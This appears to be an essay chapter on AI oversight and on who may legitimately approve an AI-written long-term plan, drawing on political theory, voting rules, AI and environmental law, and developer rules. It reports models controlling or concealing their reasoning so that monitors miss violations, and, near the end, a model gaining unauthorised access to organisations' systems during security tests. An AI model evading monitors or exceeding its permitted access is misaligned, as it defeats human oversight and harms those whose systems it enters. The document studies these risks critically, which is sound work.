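By late 2026, monitoring AI had become less reliable. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what an AI is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make this possible are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

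AI models can now do more reasoning without writing it down. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), the institute found that GPT-6 Astra could solve, without written working, maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for the earlier models it tested was about 6 minutes.

Models are also getting better at controlling the reasoning they do write down. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that GPT-6 Astra followed instructions to change its written reasoning in 60.9% of OpenAI's tests with medium-length reasoning, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Shivam's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests* reports that, only months earlier, the highest score among 13 models in an OpenAI-led study was about 15%. These tests show what models can do when told to, not how often they hide their reasoning in ordinary use.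 In OpenAI's simulation of its own coding work, GPT-6 Astra produced about half as many signs of serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol, so a model can evidently become harder to check even as its behaviour improves.

Reading a model's reasoning can mislead a reviewer. In the British simulation, GPT-6.2 Astra missed 19% of violations without the other model's full reasoning and 51% with it, according to Exame. OpenAI did not explain why, but a plausible justification may have made the violations look acceptable. In other experiments, written reasoning revealed problems that the actions alone did not, so discarding it would be a mistake.

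OpenAI is now investigating other methods, including monitors that read a model's internal activity instead of what it writes. But somebody would still have to establish what a pattern of activity means in cases where nobody knows the truth, which is the same problem as with the SmartVault's reporter.

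## Who has the right to approve

Suppose researchers solved the SmartVault problem and an AI could report truthfully on any page of the settlement plan. People would then know what the plan would do, but they might still disagree about who may approve it. Being competent to audit a plan is different from being entitled to approve it. An auditor needs skill, independence and access to the details. The best auditor of the radiation figures for year 80 might be a physicist in Geneva or an AI from a rival company, even though nobody elected either of them. An approver needs some claim to decide for the people who will live with the result. A farmer in Malawi probably can't check the plan's orbits, but the plan will affect how much sunlight and electricity her grandchildren get. That gives her a claim to a say in the decision, which expertise alone doesn't give the physicist.

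Experts who check a plan can become its approvers without anybody intending it. If a world assembly always votes as its auditors recommend, the auditors are the real approvers, even though people chose them only for their expertise.

### Four views of legitimate authority

The philosopher David Estlund uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the idea that people who know best are entitled to be in charge. A cardiologist knows far more about your heart than you do, but may not operate if you refuse. Estlund's point would apply even to a superintelligence that was always right, because it doesn't depend on doubting the expert. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, finds the same distinction between expertise and authority in *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 Wisconsin case. The state's Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a program that predicts whether offenders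 will commit further crimes, but required warnings about its limitations and didn't allow it to determine the sentence. Rost notes that this works only while judges can still form their own opinion.

Estlund shows that knowledge alone doesn't confer a right to rule, but a superintelligence might claim that right because of its good results. Rost considers this the strongest case for AI government but sees a regress in it. People need a measure of success to judge the results, and they may be unable to tell whether the measure captures what they care about without abilities that only the AI has.

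John Rawls held that political power is legitimate only under a constitution whose essentials all reasonable citizens could endorse, and that those who use that power must give reasons citizens can follow. Citizens can follow the argument that the collectors will halve the price of electricity, even if they doubt it, but not the argument that a particular number of minds got the highest score in a simulation they couldn't understand.

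Philip Pettit defines freedom as non-domination. A slave whose kind master never interferes is still unfree, because the master could interfere at any time. A benevolent superintelligence would likewise dominate people if they had no effective way to contest its decisions. By Pettit's definition, a settlement that treated everybody well would still make people less free if nobody could challenge it after year 12.

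Joseph Raz's view is the most favourable to AI. He argued that an authority is legitimate if following its directives helps people act on the reasons they already have better than relying on their own judgment would. They don't need to understand how it reaches its decisions. Hikers can sensibly follow a guide across a glacier because her groups keep coming back safely, but they have to be able to judge that record for themselves. Raz also made an exception for matters where deciding for yourself is more important than deciding well, such as whom to marry. The settlement plan has no track record, and whether to create 10 billion minds may be something humanity ought to decide for itself.

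### Rost's six conditions

Rost combines these theories with research on institutions and AI safety into six conditions that any AI in a governing role should meet. Rost then tests the conditions on a superintelligence with a narrow constitutional mandate, such as checking compliance with a treaty. In this case, ordinary governments keep all other powers, people can suspend or dissolve the AI's role, and the arrangement ends unless they periodically renew it. Rost also assumes the AI sincerely tries to do its job.

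| Condition | What it requires | Rost's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | A defensible claim to authority | Structural failure that needs new theory |
| Accountability | Openness, answers to an overseer, and sanctions | Depends on technical progress |
| Corrigibility | People can correct the AI or shut it down | Depends on technical progress |
| Non-domination | People can effectively contest its decisions | Structural failure that needs new theory |
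| Subsidiarity | It acts only where lower levels of government can't | Structural failure that better design may repair |
| Resilience | Other institutions can carry on if it fails | Structural failure that better design may repair |

A structural failure is one that engineers cannot design away while the AI's abilities are so far beyond ours. Subsidiarity fails because the AI's powers tend to grow. This can happen because legislatures give it more work when it performs well, because people forgive it for overstepping its mandate in a crisis, or because the boundary of its mandate was never clear. A constitution that is hard to amend could help with the first problem, rules agreed before a crisis with the second, and an independent body to settle boundary disputes with the third. Resilience fails because everything depends on one system. Having several AIs with different aims could help,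 since they could check each other.

The other two structural failures are harder to repair because nobody has worked out what would make a justification legitimate if citizens couldn't understand it, or how people could contest the decisions of something that outperforms them at everything. Rost argues that political theory has always assumed that rulers and the people they rule have roughly similar minds.

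Several safeguards also depend on this similarity. Even if a central bank explains itself poorly, legislators with their own economists can question its governor, check whether inflation is on target and replace the governor. Suppose three such checks each miss one bad decision in ten. If their errors are independent, all three will miss only one bad decision in 1,000. But if all three rely on overseers understanding the decision, and the overseers fail to understand one in ten, all three may miss one in ten.

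An obvious objection is that a test built from democratic theory was bound to reject a being defined as far beyond a democracy's citizens. Rost replies that the test isn't rigged, since it gives mixed results for existing institutions. That reply is fairly weak, because a test can distinguish well between central banks and courts and still be certain to fail anything incomprehensible. Rost's better reply is that each failure may come from a gap in the theory rather than a fault in the AI.

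Legitimacy also depends on why people can't follow the AI's reasoning. Rost separates opacity, where better tools might reveal the reasoning, from incomprehensibility, where people couldn't follow it even with full access. Only incomprehensibility is a structural failure. But a plan could also be too long for any one person to follow, even if every step is ordinary. If the AI's advantage comes mostly from speed and memory, thousands of people could understand the plan between them. Rost expects incomprehensibility, because a superintelligence limited to reasoning that humans can follow would lose its advantage. However, Rost accepts that the assessment would change substantially if the problem were opacity.

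Two of the strongest objections to an AI approver also apply when humans approve a plan that nobody understands. If none of a parliament's members can follow a plan, the parliament can't give citizens the reasons for it, and can tell them only that the AI recommended it. A right to override the AI is also of little use if nobody can tell when to use it.

Human approvers still have some advantages. Voters can remove them, and the approvers can refuse any plan they don't understand. Citizens can also understand trusting an adviser because it has been right before, which is how most people decide to take a vaccine. Rost suggests restricting an AI's authority to areas where people can judge it by outcomes. By that standard, a parliament could trust the AI to choose orbits for a few pilot collectors, because collisions are easy to notice, but it should not accept the 10 billion minds on trust.

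### The November 2026 dispute

In November 2026, the heads of several AI companies argued publicly about whether people should hand decisions over to AI at all. The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* reports that early that month Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that people should not give superintelligence control of the future and that this requirement should limit AI progress. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that he and his colleague Greg Brockman also rejected a gradual handover. Altman said that preventing one would require accounting for competitive pressure and unintended transfers of control.

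Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote on 22 November that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", as The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* reports. But Nash's *Anthropic CEO Denies Calling For World to ‘Surrender Human Free Will’* reports that Wang also found it hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence 1,000 times smarter than they are. He evidently doubts that the handover he opposes will be easy to prevent.

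Three days later the news site Axios reported, citing several unnamed sources, that many people inside Anthropic think humanity should surrender some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. According to Yeni Şafak's summary, some employees believe that people will and should hand over authority safely rather than fight to keep it. A follow-up by Axios, reprinted in Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026), mentions a company slide from several years ago that describes a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Anthropic disputed the report. A spokesperson said its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has repeatedly called for human control, and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

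Unnamed sources and one old slide are reasonable evidence that some people at Anthropic have thought this way, but they don't show how many do or that it is company policy. NDTV Profit quotes Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, who calls the view extraordinarily common in AI safety circles and adds that only some of the people who hold it think it is good. In *Being Against Handoverism*, the blogger thezvi considers Axios's framing uncharitable, since people already leave some decisions to AI whenever it writes code for them. He also notes that the alignment researcher Jan Leike rejects the supposed consensus.

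Amodei replied on the day of the report that turning governance over to AI is "a terrible idea". In his full reply, which NDTV Profit printed, he says defenders of autocracy have claimed for millennia that it makes better and faster decisions. He doubts this, but says that even if it were true, people should not give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security. He says the same applies to government by AI. This is close to Estlund's point about experts and bosses.

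He then distinguished governing from completing a task, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing a whole program. He thinks automating tasks could save many lives, but that people may want limits where it would destroy jobs too quickly or let AI build its successors without meaningful supervision. He wants society, governments, companies and individual consumers to each decide some of these cases, with no single decision-maker for all of them. He also accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control while selling much the same products.

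The Straits Times points out that Amodei didn't address his earlier remarks. In February he had said that people would want AI to take over where lives or safety are at stake. That fits his distinction if he meant tasks such as driving. In late 2024 he had predicted that AIs would be leaders who order humans around, but he could have predicted this without wanting it.

Under Amodei's distinction between tasks and governing, writing the settlement plan is a task, because an engineer could ask an AI for it much as a chemist asks for a new molecule. Adopting the plan is governing. After an AI designs a cancer drug, regulators, doctors and patients still have choices to make, but the settlement plan determines who will exist, what they will want and who gets the Sun's energy. If people build whatever the AI proposes, they have let it govern, even though they only asked it to complete a task.

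The distinction works less well when a world plan emerges from thousands of small jobs, each clearly a task. Leaving these jobs to many separate companies and consumers, as Amodei prefers, avoids putting anyone in charge, but it also means nobody decides on their combined result. Somebody would have to check regularly what the tasks add up to and treat that result as a matter for government.

Pope Leo XIV had drawn a similar line on 30 October, when he spoke to AI experts at the Vatican. According to Arab News' *Pope warns AI agents are ‘tools, not persons’*, he said people must always keep "effective, informed and responsible" oversight of any decision about life, freedom or the use of force. He opposed legal personhood for AI because it could obscure human responsibility and leave people who are harmed facing "a faceless entity". *IA, il monito di Leone XIV*, published by In Terris, adds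 that he would prefer a reliable system to an exceptionally powerful one whose consequences people cannot foresee or control.

By the Pope's standard, the settlement plan needs human oversight because it affects life and freedom. The standard also includes the word "informed", so a signature from somebody who doesn't know what the plan does isn't enough. He wanted people to be able to challenge decisions and get a remedy for any harm, which they could hardly do after an irreversible step. Mint's *Pope says most urgent challenge facing AI race is need for institutional* reports that he thought the principles were already known and the most urgent problem was the lack of institutions. Amodei's call for "legitimate democratic processes" leaves the same gap, since it doesn't say whose process should decide on a plan for everybody.

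### Developers, governments and expert agencies

In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (2020), Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn suggest a way to think about such questions without first agreeing on a political theory. They start with the weight someone already gives a value and ask how the arrival of superintelligence should change it. Applied to approval, this means that people who care a little about consulting foreigners on national decisions should care more when the decision will affect foreigners permanently. This approach doesn't determine which institution to choose, but it favours institutions that can represent many people and change course.

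The developer of the AI usually knows the system best and can stop it fastest. It may also be the only party that knows a plan exists. But it stands to profit if the plan is approved, and its customers and shareholders are a small part of humanity. Dario Amodei, the CEO of Anthropic, has said he is "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies and people making decisions about AI (CBS News, *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*). A developer should therefore have the power to refuse to carry out a plan, but not the power to approve it for everyone else.

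A national government has courts, police and usually some mandate from voters. It can also act quickly. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the American government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down its Fable and Mythos models, after Amazon had warned officials about a way around Fable's safeguards. Such speed is valuable in an emergency, but Axios also notes that leaving these decisions to governments could mean secretive choices with little public approval. Hashim, in *Government control of AI has begun*, argues that Congress should act instead of leaving the White House to improvise, since people who trust one president with this discretion may not trust the next. The roughly 96% of people who live outside the United States also have no vote there.

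Expert agencies already make decisions that most voters couldn't. Rost describes central banks as the most developed example. Politicians are tempted to boost the economy before elections, so legislatures give monetary policy to specialists and hold them to a clear and limited mandate. This arrangement would suit an agency that licensed individual collectors. It would suit the whole settlement much less, because inflation is measured every month and there is no comparable measure of whether a society in year 150 is good. An agency would be an excellent auditor, and it could have the power to block a plan on technical grounds but not to approve one.

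### Legislatures, citizens and international bodies

Legislators argue in public, answer to voters and can amend a proposal. They can also repeal what they passed, which is one reason people put up with laws they dislike. No British parliament, for example, can bind its successors. A legislature that approves an irreversible step binds its successors in a way it ordinarily can't, and its members will probably have left office before anyone knows whether they were right.

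A referendum gives everybody a vote, but each voter has little reason to study the plan because one vote almost never changes the result. In a citizens' assembly, perhaps a hundred people chosen by lot hear experts and discuss the matter for weeks, but nobody else has a say. Ireland has combined the two. Its assembly of 99 citizens and a chair recommended allowing abortion, and in a 2018 referendum about 66% of voters chose to remove the constitutional ban.

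The political theorist Hélène Landemore argues that groups whose members think in different ways can make better decisions than even very able individual experts. Rost points out that her argument assumes people with broadly similar minds, so it may not show that an assembly would judge better than a superintelligence. But an assembly wouldn't need better judgment if its claim to decide rests on whom it represents.

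AI can make large discussions more practical. In a 2024 study in *Science*, Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested an AI mediator on small groups in Britain. Participants wrote their opinions on a political question. A language model drafted several group statements, a second model predicted how each person would rank them, and a voting rule picked the winner. The participants then criticised the winning statement, and the AI revised it. More than 5,700 people took part in the experiments. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators about 56% of the time, and the groups tended to be less divided afterwards.

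The questions were familiar, and agreeing with a statement doesn't commit anyone to anything. A statement that most people like could also omit the most important objection. If the AI that wrote the settlement plan also summarised the debate about it, it could influence both what people discussed and what they appeared to conclude. An assembly would do better to use a mediator from another source and publish the original opinions. AI-assisted deliberation seems more useful for setting limits on a plan than for approving 40 million pages. Rost cites earlier work in which principles written through public deliberation guided an AI's behaviour as effectively as principles written by experts.

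A representative and well-informed public might still choose badly. Suppose an AI offers everybody on Earth ten billion years of wonderful lives, on condition that nobody ever uses anything outside the solar system. Most people would probably accept. Somebody who thinks other star systems could hold vastly more good lives would consider accepting a terrible mistake. The right to decide includes the right to make some mistakes, but it is less clear that it includes the right to make them for everybody who comes later.

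Among human institutions, only an international body could claim to represent everyone the plan affects. Bostrom and colleagues also argue that superintelligence makes failures of global coordination more likely and more dangerous. For example, countries that protect digital workers from mistreatment may lose business to countries that don't. An international body could apply the same rule everywhere.

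Existing bodies represent people unevenly. In the United Nations General Assembly, Tuvalu's roughly 10,000 people have the same vote as India's 1.4 billion, and many delegates represent governments that nobody elected. In the Security Council, any of the five permanent members can block a resolution. A new body could have fairer rules, but one strong enough to stop the settlement anywhere in the solar system would be hard to resist. Bostrom and colleagues think it might be an advantage for some actor to have enough power to stabilise the world in an emergency, but Pettit would ask who could stop that actor afterwards.

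The European Union has tried to limit its central institutions with a warning system. If national parliaments with a third of the allotted votes object that a proposal should be left to member states, the European Commission must review it. This first happened in 2012, when twelve parliaments objected to a proposed law on the right to strike. The Commission withdrew the proposal, but Rost notes that the Commission could have kept it and gave lack of support among governments as the reason for withdrawing it. A world body would need a stronger version, in which enough objections block a proposed step.

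### Other AIs and idealised people

Other AIs may be the only ones able to read the whole plan and notice contradictions between passages millions of pages apart, which is a good reason to use them as auditors. Making them approvers would repeat the expert/boss fallacy, the mistake of assuming that expertise gives someone the right to decide. Even several AIs may share the planner's mistakes if they come from the same company. They would also be hard to hold responsible. A minister who is dismissed or an auditor who is jailed for fraud cares about what happens to them, but nobody knows whether the same is true of a model that is deleted.

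AIs that have experiences and interests would have a stronger claim to approve such plans. The Pope denies that machines feel joy or pain, whereas Bostrom and Shulman take the possibility seriously. If some digital minds do have experiences and interests, they should have a say as members of the public rather than as experts. Counting the votes of minds that the plan would create is a separate problem, because the plan's backers could design them to agree.

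The agreement of idealised versions of living people can't replace real approval. The extrapolated Anna knows far more than the real one and is in some sense still Anna, but the real Anna hasn't agreed to anything. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that a hypothetical contract doesn't bind people as a real one does. If you would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday but nobody asked, a buyer can't take it for $100 on Tuesday, after you have learned that it is valuable. An idealised agreement may still be good evidence that a plan is fair, which would make it useful to an approver.

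Isaiah Berlin warned in 1958 about rulers who claim to act for people's "real" selves. Such rulers can ignore what people say and oppress them in the name of what they would want if they were wiser. An AI with an excellent model of Anna could make this claim more convincingly than any dictator has. A practical safeguard would be to show her the idealised verdict and let her reject it. The Last Judge would also offer some protection, but it would give one person a veto on behalf of everybody.

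### Who speaks for future people

If births continued at today's rate of about 130 million a year, around 26 billion people would be born during the settlement's 200 years. That is more than three times as many people as are now alive, and none of them could vote at the start.

Living voters don't necessarily share the interests of future people. Bostrom and colleagues note that superintelligence might lead to technology that stops people ageing, so those who care a lot about their own survival may want it soon enough to benefit. An 80-year-old might reasonably accept a 10% risk of catastrophe for a good chance of living another few centuries. People born a century later would gain nothing from the rush, and a catastrophe might prevent them from existing.

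Some governments have appointed an advocate for later generations. Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner since 2016, who can review what public bodies do and make recommendations but can't veto their decisions. A commissioner for the settlement could have a veto, but couldn't ask future people what they want. One commissioner might think they would be grateful for 10 billion new minds, while another might think they would rather have the empty space. The plan also changes where people live and whom they meet, which affects who will be born, so many of those who might complain about it in year 150 would not have existed without it.

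The commissioner could have a narrower mandate, to block a step only if it would, without a very good reason, take away later people's ability to decide for themselves. Almost any view of what future people will want is compatible with their wanting a choice. Like any policy of keeping options open, this mandate wouldn't be neutral, but it would require less guesswork than deciding what kind of society they would enjoy.

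Thomas Jefferson proposed a simpler method in a letter to James Madison in 1789. He believed that the earth belongs to the living, and he calculated from mortality tables that most of the adults alive at any time would be dead within about 19 years. He concluded that every constitution and law should expire after 19 years unless the next generation renews it. Under this rule, a 200-year settlement would need ten renewals. But its first irreversible step comes in year 12, seven years before the first renewal. Expiry dates would therefore protect future people only if the builders postponed that step or made it reversible.

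### Voting on a plan that nobody can undo

Whoever the approvers are, they need a rule for disagreements. If all 8 billion people could vote on the settlement, the number needed to stop it would vary enormously depending on the rule.

| Rule | Votes needed to stop the plan | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 4 billion | Nearly half of humanity loses permanently |
| Two-thirds majority | About 2.7 billion | A large minority can block urgent action |
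| 90% majority | About 800 million | A small minority can demand concessions |
| Unanimity | 1, or even a single abstention | Almost nothing can pass |
| Individual veto | 1 | One person can decide for everybody |

Majority rule treats voters equally and doesn't favour the existing state of affairs. It can also produce good judgments, an idea that goes back to Condorcet. If 10,001 people each have an independent 51% chance of being right, their majority is right about 98% of the time, but if each has a 49% chance, it is right only about 2% of the time. Voters who have all seen the same misleading preview might easily fall below 50%, and their mistakes wouldn't be independent, so a large turnout would not be a good reason to trust the result.

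Irreversibility weakens the case for a simple majority. People who lose an ordinary vote can accept the result because they may win next time and repeal the law. They lose that hope when the decision is permanent. They may also lose much more than the winners gain. Suppose a share s of voters each gain 1 unit from the plan and everybody else loses k units. The plan does more good than harm overall only if

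s > k/(k + 1)

If each loser loses twice as much as each winner gains, a plan needs more than two-thirds support for the total gains to exceed the total losses. If each loser loses nine times as much, it needs more than 90%. This is a rough reason to demand larger majorities for irreversible steps, though nobody knows the ratio of losses to gains in advance, and it won't be the same for everyone.

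A higher threshold also favors inaction, which can be irreversible too. If 10% of voters block a plan that would prevent a pandemic, they decide that other people will die. Large groups could threaten to block a plan to win concessions. India and China together have more than a third of the world's population, so their voters could jointly stop a plan that needed two-thirds approval. Requiring a majority of countries as well would protect small states, but the smaller half of the world's countries, with less than 5% of its people, could then block a plan. As a compromise, the European Union requires many of its laws to have the support of 55% of member states representing 65% of the population.

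Unanimity would guarantee that nobody lives under a plan they rejected. But even if each person had only a one-in-a-billion chance of refusing, the chance that all 8 billion people would agree is about 0.03%. The last person to agree could also demand an enormous payment. Giving each person a veto instead would make approval slightly easier, since people who stay silent wouldn't block the plan, but it has the same weaknesses. In the 17th and 18th centuries, any member of the Polish parliament could end its session and cancel what it had passed, and foreign governments bribed members to do so.

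An individual veto works much better when it covers only a person's own body, mind or home. No majority should be able to put somebody in an orbital settlement or copy their brain without their consent. Solar collectors are different because everybody shares the same sunlight and nobody can opt out alone.

Different steps could have different approval rules. An ordinary majority could settle anything that later voters can change. Two-thirds of voters and a majority of countries might be enough to start an irreversible step, while a third of voters could pause one for a year. The pause should end unless a larger share of voters renews it, because otherwise a third of voters could block the step permanently.

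## What existing law and company rules would review

Some steps of the settlement plan would already need government permission, whatever voting rule people chose for the rest. For example, a company needs a licence to launch a large rocket from American soil. But as of December 2026, no law appears to require anyone to examine an AI-written plan as a whole. AI laws mostly apply to developers, models and particular uses of AI, while older laws on the environment, space and biology apply to particular things a plan would build or do.

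### AI laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law in a database of AI legislation, defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 calculations to train. Most duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new model. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

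SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk determines how much of the settlement plan the law would cover. A risk meets the definition only if a model is likely enough to contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do one of three things in that incident: give expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user.

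An AI that started building energy collectors against its developer's orders might well fit this definition. An oracle that answered a question with 40 million pages would not, even if engineers built everything the pages described and the collectors dimmed the sunlight over Malawi's farms for a century. The oracle would have evaded nobody, and a hundred years of poor harvests is not a single incident. Misery among the 10 billion digital minds wouldn't count either, unless a court decided that they were people. The definition also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, which might be the builder.

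A California Assembly committee analysis called the bill "very light-touch." According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), companies hold most of the expertise, so the law relies on them to design their own safety practices and gives officials ways to check their claims. That seems a sensible way to learn about a technology that changes every few months. But a company could fully comply with its published framework without disclosing that one of its models had written a plan for the world's next two centuries.

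New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect on 1 January 2027 and largely follow California. The RAISE Act covers frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in New York, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Developers will generally have 72 hours to report serious incidents. The state's financial regulator receives the reports and may pass them to other agencies, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

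Illinois goes further by requiring an outside audit every year from 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* notes that neither California nor New York has a similar requirement. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) explains that large developers will have to show that their safety processes work as intended, not just describe them. An auditor might find that a company had skipped a risk assessment it promised to do, but could still pass a company whose model had written a disastrous plan, because the audit concerns the company's processes.

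The European Union's AI Act regulates uses as well as models. Article 14 applies to "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or helps keep a power grid safe. Makers must design these systems so that the people in charge can understand their limits, disregard their output and stop them. Those people must also be aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. For systems that identify people at a distance, two people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

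Article 14 was due to apply from August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone it until December 2027 for most high-risk uses and August 2028 for AI built into products such as lifts. The Act's rules on the most powerful general-purpose models, which require developers to assess systemic risks, have applied since August 2025. The list of high-risk uses doesn't include planning the future of the solar system, but if an AI controlled the safety equipment between the collectors and Europe's grid, Article 14 would probably let an operator override it.

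| Law | Main duties begin | What it examines | What it might catch in the settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Developers and models | An AI that builds against orders and could cause a disaster |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Developers and models | Much the same, with faster reports |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027, audits from 2028 | Developers and models, including whether safety processes work | A developer that skipped its own risk assessment |
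| Article 14 of the EU AI Act | December 2027 or August 2028 | High-risk uses | Grid software that an operator can't override |

### Environmental review

Environmental impact assessment comes closer to examining a plan, because officials must predict the effects before anyone starts building. Under the US National Environmental Policy Act of 1970, a federal agency must publish an impact statement before it takes or permits a major action that would significantly affect the environment. The statement compares the proposal with alternatives, but the agency may still choose the most harmful option if it has properly described the harm.

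In 2025 the US Supreme Court narrowed what agencies need to describe. *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* concerned an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of the Uinta Basin in Utah. The federal rail regulator had written more than 3,600 pages about the line itself, but a lower court faulted it for not fully considering extra drilling at one end and extra refining at the other. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the regulator. It held that courts should give agencies broad latitude, and that an agency needn't study the effects of separate projects, even if those effects are foreseeable.

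An agency licensing the settlement's first launch site could therefore study noise, wildlife and fuel spills, and leave out the collectors that other companies would build later. Yet most of what people need to know about a world plan is what its first step leads to. The ruling does have a clear benefit, since almost any railway leads to something else and a study of everything would never end. The Act also limits impact statements on even the most complicated projects to 300 pages, not counting appendices, while the settlement plan runs to about 40 million pages. The Act excludes federal decisions whose effects fall entirely outside American jurisdiction, which might include approval of a collector near Mercury.

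A 2001 EU directive requires an environmental assessment of many public plans and programmes, in fields such as energy and transport, that set the terms for later projects. The authority must consider reasonable alternatives and cumulative effects, consult the public, and monitor what happens afterwards. If a European government adopted the settlement plan as its energy programme, the directive might well apply. It wouldn't apply to a plan that a company kept to itself, and an assessment of effects on soil, climate and health would not obviously cover whether to create a new kind of mind.

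### Space, ocean and biological rules

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes governments responsible for what their companies do in space. Private activities there require "authorization and continuing supervision" by the appropriate state, so a state that licensed a 200-year programme in year 1 would still have to supervise it in year 90. The treaty also forbids states from claiming territory in space, which could become a problem for anyone whose collectors took up most of the useful orbits around the Sun. If a state has reason to believe that a planned activity would harmfully interfere with other countries' activities, it must consult those countries first, but they cannot veto the plan.

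States have applied these duties unevenly. China held no such consultations before it destroyed one of its own satellites in 2007 and scattered thousands of pieces of debris. In the United States, separate agencies license launches and radio frequencies, but none has clear general authority over what companies do in orbit. Companies can also seek a launch abroad. American regulators refused the start-up Swarm Technologies permission for four tiny satellites because they feared that nobody could track such small objects. Swarm launched them anyway on an Indian rocket in 2018 and later paid a $900,000 penalty.

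The London Protocol, a treaty on dumping at sea, would be relevant if the settlement plan also called for adding iron to the ocean so that plankton would absorb the carbon dioxide from thousands of launches. Its members agreed in 2008 that states should allow ocean fertilisation only for legitimate research. In 2013 they adopted a binding amendment that would require states to assess each experiment and issue a permit. The amendment defines marine geoengineering as deliberate manipulation of natural processes that might do harm, especially harm that is "widespread, long lasting or severe". This is unusually close to the definition of a world plan. But too few states have ratified the amendment for it to take effect, and the United States hasn't joined the Protocol. In 2012 a Canadian company spread about 100 tonnes of iron compounds in the Pacific, saying it wanted to restore salmon, although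 Canada was a member and had accepted the 2008 decision.

Biological review would matter if the settlement needed new microbes, for instance to recycle air. An American policy issued in 2024 required federally funded scientists to check proposed experiments against lists of dangerous organisms and dangerous results, such as making a virus spread more easily. Their institution and the funding agency would then review the riskiest work before it began, and the scientists would have to report unexpected dangers during it. However, the policy covers one experiment at a time and doesn't bind a company that takes no federal money.

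The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump ordered a stop to federal funding for dangerous "gain-of-function" research and a replacement policy within 120 days. No replacement was issued by the deadline.

### Permission to create a digital mind

No country appears to require permission to create a digital mind that may be conscious. A developer with enough computers could create a thousand of them without telling anyone, as long as it broke no other law. Butlin and Lappas's principles for responsible research into AI consciousness are voluntary, and no government has adopted Metzinger's proposed moratorium.

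Some laws require a licence to create or use beings whose moral status people dispute. In Britain nobody may create a human embryo outside the body without a licence, and researchers can't keep one for more than 14 days. British scientists also need licences for themselves, their project and their laboratory before they experiment on a living vertebrate or octopus. Parliament added octopuses and their relatives because of evidence that they can suffer, so a similar law could in principle cover machines, if inspectors could tell which machines can suffer.

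A few American states, including Idaho and Utah, have legislated in the opposite direction by barring the recognition of AI as a legal person. In those states, the settlement's 10 billion inhabitants couldn't sue over how their makers had designed them, though the laws don't forbid anyone to make conscious machines.

### What developers tell their models

Developers' own rules address irreversible actions more directly than the statutes do. In the constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic tells them to avoid drastic, catastrophic or irreversible actions and not to undermine legitimate human oversight of AI. Anthropic also says that a model working on its own should take special care before a destructive step, because pausing for human confirmation is most likely to be worthwhile then. The constitution's few absolute prohibitions include helping anyone to seize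 an extreme and illegitimate degree of control over society, or to disempower most of humanity.

To judge whether power is legitimate, Claude should consider whether someone gained it fairly, whether courts, elections or a free press can hold them to account, and whether they acted openly. A company that secretly used the settlement plan to take control of the Sun's energy would fail all three tests. An engineer who only asked for the plan probably wouldn't, so Claude could write it. Anthropic also says that giving AIs high-stakes power that people can't take back calls for extreme caution, and that it wants to avoid deciding to do so for now where possible.

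OpenAI's Model Spec, the equivalent document for its models, contains a rule that would suit a long programme. Since 2025, it has required models to act only within an agreed "scope of autonomy", which sets out which subgoals a model may pursue, what side effects are acceptable and when it must stop to ask. Every scope must include a shutdown timer, a time or condition at which the model stops unless people renew its permission. The timer is much like Jefferson's proposal that laws should expire after 19 years, but it runs for hours or days. The Spec also forbids models to pursue goals of their own, such as acquiring computing power or avoiding shutdown.

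These rules apply at the right moment, before a model acts, but they have weaknesses that a law wouldn't. The developer writes them and can change them, and Anthropic's constitution doesn't fully cover some of the company's specialised models. A model may also fail to follow them, as in the unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during Anthropic's security tests. Because the rules guide one model in one task, they can't catch a world plan that builds up from thousands of small approved steps.

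### Proposals in Washington

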